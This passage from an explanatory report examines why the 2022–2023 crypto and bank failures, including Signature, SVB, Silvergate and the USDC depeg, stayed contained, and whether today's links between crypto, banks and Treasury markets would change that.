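The connection to crypto is even weaker for First Republic. It received deposits on 9 March, when money was pouring out of SVB, and lost $25 billion the next day, after SVB had closed. Many of its customers knew SVB's customers or banked with both. First Republic's trouble therefore came mainly from SVB's failure and its own paper losses.

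SVB and First Republic had 78 per cent of the four failed banks' combined assets. The crypto crash clearly caused the failure of only the smallest bank, Silvergate, though it contributed to Signature's. There is also no good reason to blame crypto for the slump in venture capital, since rising interest rates had hurt both crypto and venture capital.

Some commentators blamed technology rather than any one industry. Kelly and Rose doubt that phone apps and social media contributed much, because most of the money belonged to companies that had been able to wire large sums for decades. A review of research for the Basel Committee, which sets international bank rules, reached a similar view. According to Ledger Insights, it concluded that technology sped up the runs mainly by spreading information and helping depositors coordinate. The five crypto platforms that failed in 2022 did all their business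 online, but their runs took ten days on average.

### Did regulators close Signature to send a message?

Barney Frank, a former congressman who helped write the American banking reforms after the 2008 crisis, was a director of Signature when it failed. He argued that regulators had closed the bank to send a message against crypto, and Blockworks reports that he also suggested it was solvent when they took it over. Some people in the crypto industry complained that a later congressional hearing barely discussed the question.

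Within days, New York's Department of Financial Services denied that the closure had anything to do with crypto and said that the bank had failed to provide reliable and consistent data. The FDIC's review supports the claim about the data. Examiners told Signature before and during the final weekend that it was understating how many of its bonds it had already pledged. It produced an accurate list only on the day it closed. Signature also told regulators that it expected large deposits from customers who had left SVB, which the department considered overly optimistic.

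Frank may have been right that Signature was solvent. Its paper losses were modest, and it might have been able to repay everyone if it had months to sell its assets. The FDIC's early estimate that the failure would cost its insurance fund $2.5 billion does not prove him wrong, because a bank's assets usually fetch less after it has failed. But Signature was $4.9 billion short of what it had to pay on Monday morning, and being solvent would not have covered that. The Federal Reserve announced a new lending programme on Sunday evening that might have narrowed the gap. How much it would have helped depends on how many government bonds Signature had left to pledge, and the bank had been getting that figure wrong.

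Critics also point to how the FDIC treated Signature's crypto customers after the closure. It sold most of the bank's deposits to Flagstar Bank on 20 March, but the sale excluded those customers, according to National Law Review's *Silicon Valley Bank Failure, Receivership and Sale*. The FDIC returned about $4 billion to them and planned to close any remaining accounts by 5 April, as Unlock Blockchain reports. Regulators had also publicly warned banks about relying on crypto two months before the closure. These facts suggest that officials or Flagstar did not want Signature's crypto business to continue, but they do not show that officials would have let the bank open on Monday if its customers had come from another industry.

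Regulators may also have had a motive unrelated to their views on crypto. The New York City Bar Association's *Observations and Implications of the Fallout from Silvergate, SVB and Signature* reports that many commentators thought New York's fear of contagion was decisive. If Signature had opened on Monday and stopped paying depositors by noon, depositors at other banks would have seen it. Closing the bank on Sunday avoided that.

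The best comparison is with First Republic, which had no notable crypto business. It lost 14 per cent of its deposits on the same Friday that Signature lost 20 per cent, and its paper losses were much larger than Signature's. The FDIC prepared to take over First Republic that weekend too, but let it open on Monday after concluding that it could meet that day's withdrawals. The decisions fit a simple rule that a bank could open if it had enough money for Monday's withdrawals. By the FDIC's figures, Signature had well under half of what it needed. The decisions also fit a campaign against crypto, since regulators spared the bank with no notable crypto business, but the rule is a simpler explanation.

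## Why did the damage stop where it did?

Five things could explain why the crypto failures did so little harm elsewhere. Crypto was small beside the rest of finance, banks owned little of it, and people mostly used it to trade more crypto. Supervisors had also discouraged banks from getting involved, and in March 2023 the US government protected the depositors of two failed banks. All five explanations can be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about another episode. The protection of depositors in March 2023 cannot explain why markets stayed calm in 2022, when no government rescued Terra, Celsius or FTX.

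### Small size and few bank holdings

At its peak, crypto made up about 1 per cent of the world's financial assets. The wealth lost in a crash plausibly grows in proportion to the size of the market, but size is a poor guide to panics. SVB's assets came to about 7 per cent of the crypto market's peak value, yet its failure led to emergency action within two days, and the loss of $1.8 trillion in crypto value did not. SVB held money that companies needed for their next payroll, and most of them could withdraw it at once.

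The best figures on banks' own crypto holdings come from the first detailed survey by the Basel Committee, the international rule-setter for banks. *Banks' exposures to cryptoassets* (Corrias, 2022) analyses the survey, which covered the end of 2021, a few weeks after crypto prices peaked. Only 19 banks reported any exposure, while the Committee's wider monitoring exercise covered 182. The 19 banks' crypto exposures came to €9.4 billion, or 0.14 per cent of their total exposures. Across all 182 banks, the share was 0.01 per cent.

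Most of this came from work for customers and did not put the banks' own money at risk on token prices. Half came from services such as safekeeping tokens, and another 46 per cent from trading and clearing. If a token in safekeeping loses 80 per cent of its price, the customer bears the loss. Only about 4 per cent, or roughly €400 million, came from owning crypto or lending to firms and people exposed to it.

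A simple calculation shows how little harm a crash could have done by this route. Take a bank whose capital equals 5 per cent of its total exposures, and suppose that it loses every cent of a crypto exposure of 0.14 per cent:

0.14 / 5 = 2.8 per cent of its capital

A bank can be in danger even when the average looks safe, and two banks accounted for more than half of the €9.4 billion. Two of the smaller banks appeared to specialise in crypto. Corrias also warns that some banks may have over- or under-reported, because the survey was new and banks classified their activities differently. But even a total ten times as large would have been only about 0.1 per cent of the whole sample's exposures.

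Banks' low crypto holdings are therefore a good explanation for why the fall in token prices did not bankrupt them, and another crash should have the same result as long as banks still own little crypto. This explanation does not extend to the dollars that crypto firms deposited at banks. The survey covered banks' investments, loans and services, but not these deposits. On the same date, Silvergate and Signature together held $42.8 billion in such deposits, about four times all the exposures that the 19 banks reported.

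### Who needed crypto to keep working?

The failure of a financial system can do great harm if other people's work depends on it. Suppose two lenders fail, each with $1 billion of loans. One lent to a hedge fund that buys tokens, and the other lent to 2,000 shops that use the credit to buy inventory. The hedge fund then buys fewer tokens, but the shops have to find another lender before their next delivery. Those that can't have to cancel their orders, and their suppliers lose money too.

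Crypto lending in 2022 mostly funded trading by hedge funds and similar firms. Celsius, Genesis and Voyager had lent to firms such as Three Arrows and Alameda, which traded tokens. In February 2022 the Financial Stability Board found that crypto was not widely used in the critical financial services on which the real economy depends, including payments. People used stablecoins mainly to move between ordinary currencies and other tokens. So when a crypto lender closed, crypto traders lost credit, but no mortgage or factory order is known to have depended on that credit.

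Regulators feared that SVB's failure would harm businesses, according to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by the audit office of the US Congress. Many of the bank's uninsured depositors were companies, and losing access to their money even briefly could have delayed wages. Celsius had frozen the accounts of more than half a million customers nine months earlier. This was a disaster for many of them, but the official assessments of 2022 describe no comparable disruption to businesses outside crypto.

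If this explanation is right, how a system is used matters more than its size. A small system that companies use to pay wages could do more damage than a much larger one that people use to speculate. The protection could also disappear quickly. A payroll company might start paying workers in a stablecoin within a month, without any bank buying tokens or the crypto market growing.

The evidence is mostly that nobody found wider harm, which is a weakness because the data have known gaps. A small business that had put its cash in Celsius and then missed a payment would probably not have appeared in any official statistics, but a widespread failure of payments would have been much harder to miss.

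### Did supervisors keep banks out?

On 3 January 2023, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, warned US banks about crypto in their *Joint Statement on Crypto-Asset Risks to Banking Organizations* (2023). They wrote that crypto risks that banks could not control must not "migrate to the banking system". They considered it highly likely to be unsafe for a bank to issue crypto-assets on a public ledger or to own such assets for itself. They also warned that crypto customers and stablecoin issuers might suddenly withdraw their deposits. But they told banks that they were "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving any particular type of customer.

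This came eight weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, too late to explain much about where the damage stopped. But the three agencies had already asked banks to report their crypto plans, the OCC in November 2021, the FDIC in April 2022 and the Federal Reserve in August 2022. The FDIC also sent some banks "pause letters", asking them to stop or not expand their crypto activities while it reviewed them. According to *FDIC Strategies Related to Crypto-Asset Risks* (2023), a report by the agency's inspector general, the FDIC sent these letters between March 2022 and May 2023. By January 2023 it knew of 96 banks under its supervision that were active in crypto or had expressed interest.

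The letters evidently discouraged banks. The inspector general found that the FDIC had not set a timetable for answering the banks or told them what would end the review. When the FDIC released more of the correspondence in February 2025, its acting chairman, Travis Hill, said that supervisors had resisted nearly all the banks' requests. He said banks had faced repeated questions and months of silence, and as a result "the vast majority of banks simply stopped trying". In testimony published by the House Financial Services Committee (2025), Paul Grewal of Coinbase argued that the wording of the joint statement had hidden what the FDIC was doing.

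Neither Hill nor Coinbase was neutral, since Hill had long criticised the policy and Coinbase stood to gain from easier access to banks. But the letters exist, and the inspector general had described the same uncertainty in 2023, when the policy was still in place. The inspector general also criticised the FDIC for failing to assess how serious the crypto risks were, so the agency was holding banks back without knowing how much danger they were in.

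The timing makes it doubtful that the pause letters kept banks safe in 2022. The first ones went out four months after crypto prices peaked, and the Basel survey had already found that banks held very little crypto. Banks in Europe and elsewhere, which the FDIC did not supervise, also held little. International rule-making may have had more influence, because the Basel Committee had proposed strict treatment of banks' crypto holdings in June 2021. Banks may also have stayed away for their own reasons, since an asset that can halve in price within months is risky to buy with depositors' money. The letters probably had more effect on new services that banks would otherwise have started in 2022.

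Supervisors also paid less attention to deposits, the route by which crypto did reach banks. The FDIC's list of activities for banks to report included holding a stablecoin's reserves but not the everyday deposits of a crypto exchange. The list was open-ended, and some banks did report deposit services. The Federal Reserve had regarded Silvergate's crypto deposits as ordinary banking.

Keeping most banks out of crypto can make a crash worse for the banks that still serve crypto firms. Suppose crypto firms have $40 billion to deposit and withdraw half of it in a crash. If 400 banks share the deposits equally, each loses $50 million in deposits. If only two banks will take them, each loses $10 billion. Silvergate and Signature had built up their crypto business before the official pressure of 2022, so that pressure did not create this concentration. But Silvergate had found its opportunity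 in 2013 because crypto companies were struggling to find banks.

If the damage was contained because policy discouraged banks from dealing in crypto, the protection will last only as long as the policy. This explanation would also account for the severe damage to Silvergate, a bank that specialised in crypto, and the slight damage to the many banks that had stayed out.

### How the rescue worked

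US law normally requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. Congress adopted this rule in 1991, after a long banking crisis in which regulators had often kept weak banks open and added to the losses. Under the rule, the FDIC cannot protect uninsured depositors if doing so would cost the fund more. Those depositors then receive a share of what the bank's assets sell for, and they may have to wait for it.

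The systemic risk exception lifts this rule. Two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend it in writing. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President, must then determine that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that protecting depositors would prevent or reduce the harm. On 12 March 2023 both boards voted unanimously for the exception, and Secretary Janet Yellen invoked it for SVB and Signature.

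GAO lists six grounds for the recommendation: runs on other banks, pressure on those banks' cash, a fall in lending, disruption to companies, lower confidence in similar banks, and harm to the wider economy. Most are steps in one sequence. If SVB's depositors lose money, uninsured depositors elsewhere withdraw theirs. Their banks save cash by lending less or paying more to borrow, and companies that cannot get credit or reach their deposits pay workers and suppliers late.

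Regulators had evidence that this had begun. On Friday 10 March, several banks with large uninsured deposits were struggling to meet withdrawals. Over the weekend the Treasury learned of runs at more banks, and FDIC staff found that companies had made several of the large withdrawals. Regional bank shares had just suffered their worst week since 2009. None of the six grounds concerned crypto.

The guarantee applied only to SVB and Signature. To help other banks, the Federal Reserve announced the Bank Term Funding Program the same evening, and the Treasury pledged $25 billion to cover possible losses on it. Banks could borrow for up to a year against government bonds and similar assets, which the Federal Reserve counted at face value rather than at their lower market price. The invented bank described earlier lost $7.5 million when it had to raise $30 million by selling bonds at 80 cents on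 the dollar. Under the programme, it could have borrowed the $30 million against bonds with that face value and booked no loss.

The loan let the bank spread its loss over time rather than avoid it. If the bank paid 4.5 per cent on the loan while its bonds earned 1.5 per cent, it lost $900,000 a year. But depositors who knew about the programme had less reason to fear that a wave of withdrawals would bankrupt their bank, so they were less likely to withdraw their money.

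Conditions improved unevenly over the following weeks. Deposits at banks outside the largest 25 fell for two weeks after 8 March and then began to recover. Those banks' borrowing jumped in the week of the failures and was much lower by the end of the month. But the price of insurance against default by regional banks kept rising until the end of March, and First Republic failed on 1 May despite the new lending programme.

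Some of the market stress was also milder than the emergency measures might suggest. GAO found that expected swings in share prices rose less than in several episodes of 2022, and that large financial firms' short-term borrowing costs rose about as much as they had several times that year. Either a rescue that worked quickly or a panic that was never as dangerous as officials feared could explain these figures.

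### Who paid, and how much was due to crypto?

The FDIC protected uninsured depositors at the two banks by taking on losses they would otherwise have borne. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) estimates those losses at $16.7 billion. The estimate changes as the FDIC sells the banks' assets, and in mid-2024 it was $19.2 billion. The FDIC is recovering the money through a special charge on the 110 banks that had more than $5 billion of uninsured deposits, so the cost falls on banks that survived, and perhaps on their customers, rather than directly on taxpayers.

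Uninsured depositors would have lost only about a tenth of their money on average. GAO's figures for deposits and uninsured shares imply that the two banks still had about $164 billion of uninsured deposits when they failed, and the loss would have been $16.7 billion. The true average would probably have been somewhat higher, because GAO's deposit total for Signature matches the bank's year-end balance, before the run. On these figures, a company with $10 million at one of the banks would have lost about $1 million on average and waited for part of the rest. The wait could have done more harm than the loss if the company had wages to pay that Friday.

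Very little of the $16.7 billion can be charged to crypto. In March 2023 the FDIC expected SVB's failure to cost its insurance fund about $20 billion and Signature's about $2.5 billion. If the cost of protecting uninsured depositors divides in the same proportion, Signature's part is:

16.7 × 2.5 / (20 + 2.5) ≈ $1.9 billion

Attributing all of Signature's $1.9 billion cost to crypto would overstate crypto's share, because about four fifths of the bank's deposits came from other customers. A fifth of the cost is less than $0.4 billion. Silvergate cost the insurance fund nothing. By this rough method, crypto accounts for between 2 and 11 per cent of the total cost, depending on whether it is assigned a fifth of Signature's cost or all of it. The calculation leaves out the possibility that Silvergate's closure hastened the run on SVB, an effect nobody can estimate. But SVB's losses came from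 its bonds and would have existed whenever its depositors left.

If the rescue stopped the damage, officials would have to act as quickly again to contain another episode. The rescue may also have made another episode more likely. Most of the research GAO reviewed suggests that people who expect protection monitor their bank less closely, which lets the bank take more risk. Officials did not rescue the shareholders and managers of the banks that failed in 2023, so bank owners still have reason to be careful, but large depositors have less reason than before.

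### When a bank's failure hit a stablecoin

SVB's failure also sent trouble from ordinary finance into crypto. USD Coin (USDC), the second-largest stablecoin, is backed by dollars and short-term US government debt, and its issuer, Circle, redeems each coin for a dollar. At about 10 p.m. on Friday 10 March 2023, Circle announced that it could not get $3.3 billion, around 8 per cent of its reserves, out of SVB. USDC fell as low as 86 cents over the weekend.

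*In the Shadow of Bank Runs* (Du, Sonawane and Watsky, 2025) reconstructs that weekend hour by hour from ledger and price data. Redemptions of USDC rose sharply after regulators closed SVB and peaked shortly before Circle announced that it had money there, so some holders had evidently guessed or known already. Circle then nearly stopped redeeming USDC because banks were closed until Monday.

A bank can temporarily halt a run by closing, but USDC holders could still sell to each other. Trading on exchanges reached nearly $2 billion an hour on Saturday. Most holders always have to sell this way, because Circle redeems USDC only for selected institutions.

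The price fell further than the missing money could justify. The loss per token is the share of reserves that is stuck, multiplied by the share of it that is never recovered:

if everything at SVB is lost: 8% × 100% = 8 cents, so USDC is worth 92 cents

if a tenth is lost: 8% × 10% = 0.8 cents, so USDC is worth just over 99 cents

Sellers who accepted 86 cents took a bigger loss than they would have if SVB had repaid nothing. They may have feared for Circle's deposits at other banks, which included Signature. They may also have doubted that Circle could stay in business. Circle promised on Saturday to cover any shortfall with its own resources and, if necessary, money from outside investors. But losing a tenth of its money at SVB would have cost it $330 million, nearly all of the $340 million it had in shareholders' equity at the end of 2023. Other sellers may have needed dollars before Monday.

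Several other tokens fell too, including some with no money at either bank:

| Token | Connection to the failed banks | Price over the weekend |
|---|---|---|
| USDC | $3.3 billion of reserves at SVB | Low of 86 cents |
| Dai | Automatic one-for-one swaps with USDC | Fell largely in step with USDC |
| USDP | Automatic one-for-one swaps with Dai | Low of about 91 cents |
| GUSD | Automatic one-for-one swaps with Dai | Low of about 96 cents |
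| TUSD | Some reserves at Signature | Fell below a dollar |
| Tether (USDT) and Binance USD (BUSD) | Traders treated them as safe | Slightly above a dollar |

Dai fell because of a program meant to keep its price steady. Its issuer, MakerDAO, normally creates Dai by lending it to people who pledge other tokens, typically worth one and a half times the loan. The program also let traders swap one USDC for one new Dai, or one Dai for one USDC, whatever their market prices. When USDC fell to 90 cents, a trader could buy a million of them for $900,000 and swap them for a million Dai. Selling the Dai at 97 cents each brought in $970,000, a profit of $70,000 before costs. Traders kept doing this until Dai was almost as cheap as USDC.

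The program took in about a billion USDC on each of two days, roughly the daily limit. So MakerDAO was issuing new Dai at full value in exchange for USDC that had lost part of its value. The trouble then spread through similar programs to two other stablecoins, USDP and GUSD. Traders bought cheap Dai, swapped it for these coins, and sold them. Over 400 million USDP, more than half of all the USDP in existence, left MakerDAO's program this way.

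On Saturday morning MakerDAO proposed a much lower daily limit and a 1 per cent fee on swaps. The holders who govern it approved the change in just over two hours. But its rules imposed a 48-hour delay, so the new limit took effect on Monday, when most of the turmoil had passed.

USDC rose sharply after the US authorities announced on Sunday evening that they would protect all of SVB's depositors. It returned to a dollar on Monday, when Circle, its issuer, started redeeming it again. Most of the recovery came before redemptions resumed, so the guarantee probably did more to restore the price than the reopening of the banks. The guarantee was meant to protect bank depositors, but it also saved USDC because Circle was one of them.

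Du and colleagues warn that the trouble could have spread back to ordinary finance. Without the guarantee, Circle might have run out of accessible cash and had to sell US Treasury debt in the middle of a bank panic. Even with the guarantee, its cash at US financial institutions fell from $11.5 billion on 6 March to $3.7 billion on 31 March. Circle also moved most of its remaining bank deposits to the largest banks, and by April it held over 90 per cent of its cash there, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Stablecoins and (Non)Crypto Shocks* (2026).

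It is unclear how much damage Circle would have done by selling its Treasury debt. Du and colleagues cite research estimating that unusually large flows into stablecoins lower the interest rate on three-month Treasury debt by 2 to 2.5 hundredths of a percentage point, and that outflows raise it by two to three times as much. That implies a small rise of 4 to 7.5 hundredths. A run on all of USDC's roughly $40 billion could have had a larger effect than the flows in the estimate. But investors who leave banks often buy Treasury debt, which would have made it easier for the market to absorb Circle's sales. The greater danger was probably a faster loss of deposits at the banks that held Circle's cash.

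### What would have happened without the rescue?

Regulators expected runs at many more banks if uninsured depositors at SVB and Signature faced losses on Monday 13 March. The Congressional Research Service says other banks might instead have met the withdrawals on their own, and conditions might have settled. It also warns that officials with broad emergency powers may use them before the need is proven. GAO thinks the rescue probably helped, but concludes that nobody can know how markets would have behaved without it. Nobody can separate the effects of the guarantee from those of the emergency lending programme either, because the authorities announced both on the same evening.

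The calm that followed reveals surprisingly little about which view is right. Suppose that the banking system was either fragile, so that dozens of banks would have failed without help, or sturdy, so that the pressure would have faded. An observer thinks the two equally likely. Suppose also that a rescue brings calm 90 per cent of the time in a fragile system, and that calm follows 98 per cent of the time in a sturdy one. Once calm has followed a rescue, the chance that the system was fragile is:

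(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 48 per cent

The observer started at 50 per cent and has learned almost nothing, because the better the rescue works, the less its success shows about whether it was needed.

Evidence from before the announcement is more informative. Banks were already struggling with withdrawals on Friday, and the runs had spread by the weekend, so more banks would probably have failed, or failed sooner, if the authorities had imposed losses on depositors. First Republic is the clearest candidate, since it failed even with help. But the record of that weekend comes largely from the agencies that recommended the rescue and had to document the case for it, and it cannot establish whether two more banks would have failed or fifty.

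Past uses of the exception don't settle the matter either. Officials had invoked it five times before, all during the 2008–09 crisis, and never for a bank the FDIC had already taken over. There is no comparable failure in which large depositors lost money and the rest of the system had to manage without help.

The other four explanations are hard to separate for a different reason. In 2022 crypto was small, banks owned little of it, few businesses relied on it, and supervisors were wary, and there is no year to compare in which only one of these conditions was missing. SVB helps a little, because it was much smaller than the crypto market but many companies relied on it for everyday payments, and its failure caused far more alarm. This suggests that crypto's lack of practical use protected the economy more than its small size did. There is also good evidence that banks' small holdings mattered,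 since they limited direct losses whatever else happened.

Cornelli and colleagues published their verdict in February 2023, before the government had rescued anyone, so it avoids part of this problem. Silvergate also wound down without a public guarantee. Signature was the only bank with a large crypto business that the authorities rescued, and nobody knows how far the damage would have spread if its depositors had lost money.

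## Would the same failures stay contained with today's links?

*Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries* (Garcia Ocampo, Goodrich and Lovicu, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), puts the value of crypto-assets at about $3 trillion at the end of 2025. That is roughly the same as at the peak in November 2021, though prices have fallen since the end of 2025. If another crash did more damage than the last one, it would probably be because crypto has closer ties to ordinary finance, not because the market is larger.

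### Who owns crypto or lends against it now?

In January 2024 the US securities regulator approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin. People can buy shares in them through an ordinary brokerage account, without using a crypto exchange. More investors can therefore lose money on bitcoin, but the funds are unlikely to spread the losses. A fund owes its investors only the current value of its bitcoin. If the price halves, it owes an investor who had $10,000 in the fund only $5,000. Celsius, by contrast, had promised to return a fixed number of coins, so a shortfall could bankrupt it.

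Companies that hold crypto as a reserve are more fragile if they borrow to buy it. MicroStrategy, now called Strategy, owned about 130,000 bitcoin at the end of 2022 and more than 600,000 by late 2025. A company with $10 billion of bitcoin and $3 billion of debt can absorb a 70 per cent fall in the price before it owes more than it owns. It may have to sell bitcoin much earlier if a debt falls due and nobody will lend to it. Most of the losses would then fall on other bitcoin owners and the company's investors. They would spread further only if those investors had also borrowed heavily.

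In December 2022, the Basel Committee completed a strict standard for banks' crypto holdings. It requires roughly a dollar of capital for every dollar of bitcoin that a bank owns. It also caps holdings of such tokens at 2 per cent of the bank's core capital, so the bank could lose no more than that even if they became worthless. The standard was due to apply from January 2026, but the United States had not adopted it, and in late 2025 the Committee agreed to speed up a review of parts of it. Garcia Ocampo and colleagues report that large global banks' crypto exposures are still small but growing.

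Banks can also lend against crypto. A bank that lends $60 against $100 of bitcoin loses money only if the price falls by more than 40 per cent before it can sell the bitcoin and the borrower can't pay the difference. Such loans are safest when the borrower has few other assets whose prices move with bitcoin's, which was not true of Three Arrows.

Another new link is through firms that trade derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. PYMNTS's *CFTC Says FIs Can Count Stablecoins as Financial Resources, Not Cash* reports that the US derivatives regulator now lets these firms count some stablecoins towards certain financial requirements. The firms must value the coins at a discount and cannot count them towards the minimum cash they need in an emergency. These limits matter because the stablecoin USDC fell to 86 cents over one weekend in 2023.

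### Where do crypto firms keep their dollars?

In March and April 2025, the three US federal bank regulators withdrew their joint statements of early 2023, including the warning that crypto firms' deposits could leave quickly. They did not replace it with an equally specific warning. They also stopped requiring banks to notify them or get their consent before starting crypto activities, and said they would monitor the risks through ordinary examinations.

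This could make the banking system safer or more dangerous. If many banks accept crypto firms as customers, each will depend on them less than Silvergate did. But ordinary examinations failed to restrain Silvergate, whose supervisors regarded crypto deposits as normal banking. A small bank could again build its business on one industry, and outsiders might not notice, because banks' standard accounts don't break down deposits by industry.

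Large banks can withstand withdrawals by crypto firms much better than small banks can. Silvergate lost $7 billion of deposits in the last quarter of 2022, more than half of what it had. A bank with $2 trillion in deposits would lose about 0.35 per cent of them in the same withdrawal. Circle, the issuer of USDC, moved nearly all its cash to the largest banks after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Its withdrawals are therefore less likely to bring down a bank, but one issuer's choice is little evidence of where hundreds of exchanges and trading firms keep their cash.

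Stablecoins can also change what kind of deposits banks have. Suppose that 10,000 people each move €1,000 from a savings account into a stablecoin, and the issuer puts the €10 million in a bank. The banking system has as much money as before, but 10,000 small insured deposits have become one large deposit, almost all of it uninsured. The issuer will withdraw it when the coin's holders want their money back. European Union rules encourage such large deposits by requiring issuers to keep at least 30 per cent of their reserves in banks.

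Few households have moved much money this way so far. In an ECB survey of 11 euro-area countries in August 2025, 5 per cent of consumers lived in a household where someone owned stablecoins, according to *Ψηφιακά δολάρια* (2026), an article in the Greek financial publication Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Ownership of any kind of crypto had risen from 9.8 to 13 per cent in nine months. The survey counted owners, not the amounts they held, so it cannot show how much money had left banks.

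If stablecoins grow much larger, small firms might find it harder to borrow. *Stablecoins After GENIUS* (Liang and Neiman, 2026) lists this as one of the drawbacks to weigh against cheaper payments and stronger demand for US government debt. A local bank can lend its deposits to a restaurant, but a stablecoin issuer that holds only cash and government debt cannot.

### What would a run on stablecoins do to government debt?

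The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of coins, limited to cash, bank deposits, Treasury debt that matures within 93 days, and a few similar assets. Issuers must publish the make-up of their reserves every month, and if an issuer fails, coin holders have priority over its other creditors. Regulators were still finalising the detailed rules in August 2026, and the law takes effect by January 2027.

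The largest stablecoin issuers had already bought large amounts of Treasury bills, which are US government debts due within a year. Ahmed and Aldasoro (2025), in *Stablecoins and safe asset prices*, a BIS working paper revised in February 2026, calculate that issuers held $153 billion of bills in December 2025. Tether kept 63 per cent of its reserves in bills and Circle 32 per cent. Issuers bought $33 billion of bills in 2025, about as much as the largest investors did. In 2022 the main worry was that issuers would dump commercial paper. The Treasury bill market is safer and, at over $7 trillion, far larger.

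Measuring how stablecoins affect bill prices is difficult because higher interest on bills gives people less reason to hold coins that pay none, and a general panic can move both markets at once. Ahmed and Aldasoro therefore looked for changes in demand for stablecoins that were unrelated to interest rates. They took movements in crypto prices and removed whatever shares, gold, oil, the dollar and other financial indicators could explain. The remaining movements reflected events such as the collapse of Terra or the launch of a token named after Donald Trump, which moved money into or out of stablecoins without much disturbing other markets.

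They found that when $3.5 billion flowed into stablecoins over five days, the yield on three-month bills fell by 2.5 to 3.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The effect was 5 to 8 basis points when bills were scarce, for example when the US government was close to its legal debt limit. When bills were plentiful, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

*Foreign demand for stablecoins and the US dollar* (Ahmed and Aldasoro, 2026), a newer paper by the same economists, instead estimates the effect from shocks to a single coin on a single ledger, such as a large client cashing in its coins. The yield fell by nearly 4 basis points within ten days, and the effect had disappeared after about thirty days.

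A stress example can use these estimates in reverse. Suppose that holders redeem a tenth of the main dollar stablecoins in one week. These coins were worth about $270 billion at the end of 2025, and the market has been roughly flat since. If issuers draw on all their reserves equally, then:

coins redeemed = 10% × $270 billion = $27 billion

bills sold = 10% × $153 billion = $15.3 billion

rise in yield = (27 / 3.5) × 4 ≈ 31 basis points

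The last line uses $27 billion because the research measures money entering or leaving stablecoins, not the bills that issuers buy or sell. The answer depends heavily on the estimate:

| Estimate | Effect of $3.5 billion | Implied effect of $27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper, average over the whole period | 2.5–3.5 basis points | 19–27 basis points |
| Bulletin of December 2026 | nearly 4 | about 31 |
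| Working paper, bills scarce | 5–8 | 39–62 |
| First version of the working paper, outflows only | 6–8 | 46–62 |

The last row comes from the BIS summary of the May 2025 version of *Stablecoins and safe asset prices*. The revised paper's main results do not rely on a separate estimate for outflows. Ahmed and Aldasoro still think a run could have a larger effect than their figures imply, because an issuer can choose when to buy bills but may have to sell them immediately.

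All these answers extrapolate far beyond the evidence. From January 2021 to March 2025, the worst five-day outflow from the six coins in the study was $4.0 billion, about a seventh of the outflow in the example. Tether's coin alone lost $8.7 billion in its worst five days, and USDC lost $6.5 billion in its worst five, which suggests that many people who fled one coin bought another. In that case, one issuer sells bills while a rival buys them. If people lost faith in all stablecoins at once, no rival would be buying to offset the sales.

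There are also reasons to think the example exaggerates the effect. In the same period, outflows from money market funds, which buy much the same bills, reached as much as $296 billion over five days. Estimates from the US central bank's bond purchases imply that buying $100 billion of longer-term debt lowers its yield by 5 to 15 basis points. At that rate, $27 billion would move yields by only 1 to 4 basis points. Ahmed and Aldasoro acknowledge that their estimate is large by comparison, though studies of short-term debt have found effects closer to theirs. People who redeem stablecoins may also put the dollars into a money market fund, which then buys bills.

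Issuers would lose little on the sales. A rise of 62 basis points in the yearly yield lowers the price of a three-month bill by about a quarter of that, or 0.16 per cent. On $15.3 billion of bills, the loss would be about $24 million. Silvergate lost far more on its bond sales because most of its bonds had many years to run. Short-dated reserves also turn into cash as they mature. If an issuer's bills fall due evenly over 93 days, about 7.5 per cent of them mature each week, so it would have to sell only a quarter of the bills in the example. It would still remove a buyer from the market by not replacing the bills that matured.

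Speed is a greater danger than losses. People can sell stablecoins at any hour, but the markets for Treasury debt close at night and at weekends. The Financial Stability Board described this mismatch to the G20 governments in October 2026 as one of three dangers, according to iProUP's *Organismo internacional advierte que stablecoins representan un "riesgo sistémico"* (2026). Even under the GENIUS Act, an issuer with perfect reserves could be unable to sell them for a whole weekend while its coin trades below a dollar, and issuers cannot borrow from the US central bank as banks can.

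### Which crypto firms now act like banks?

Most large crypto platforms offer accounts like those at Celsius. Garcia Ocampo and colleagues reviewed the terms and conditions of eight, including Binance, Coinbase and Kraken, between November 2025 and March 2026. Seven offered "earn" accounts, which pay a return on customers' tokens. In the riskier versions, the tokens become the platform's property and the customer becomes an unsecured creditor. All eight also lent customers money to trade with, and six had issued their own token, as FTX and Celsius had.

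An industry report they cite estimates that 20 to 34 million people use earn accounts or similar products at the five largest platforms, compared with the roughly half a million people Celsius owed money to. The comparison is loose because the larger figure includes "staking", in which customers commit tokens to help run a ledger and the platform may not lend them out. Even so, a freeze at one of these platforms could affect far more people than the failure of Celsius did.

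Platforms also still promise customers quicker access to their tokens than their assets may allow. Customers can often ask for their tokens back at any time, while some platforms use the tokens to fund loans of up to 90 days. Many platforms reserve the right to suspend withdrawals whenever they choose. Doing so would keep them from running out of cash, but it could frighten customers of other platforms. Voyager's customers started leaving on the day Celsius froze its own customers' accounts.

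Most of these platforms publish no balance sheet, so customers can judge their own platform by little more than how closely it resembles one that has just failed. A sound platform cannot easily prove that it is sound. US banks must publish detailed accounts every quarter, though Signature failed despite this requirement.

Garcia Ocampo and colleagues describe 2022 as a chain in which Celsius's failure led to Three Arrows' insolvency and finally to FTX's collapse. The court documents fit that sequence poorly, since Three Arrows had lost heavily on Terra a month before Celsius froze withdrawals. Limits on loans between platforms would help a great deal next time if such loans are what cause platforms to fail, but platforms that hold similar tokens and make similar promises could still fail together without lending each other anything.

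The paper gives less evidence that such failures would reach banks. It points to joint products, exchange-traded funds, and banks that safeguard tokens for customers. Most of these links put customers' money at risk rather than the bank's own, as in the Basel survey of 2021. They could still hurt the bank's reputation. If a bank sells a crypto product that a platform runs behind the scenes, customers may blame the bank when the platform freezes, and some may move their deposits.

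### The crash of 10 October 2025

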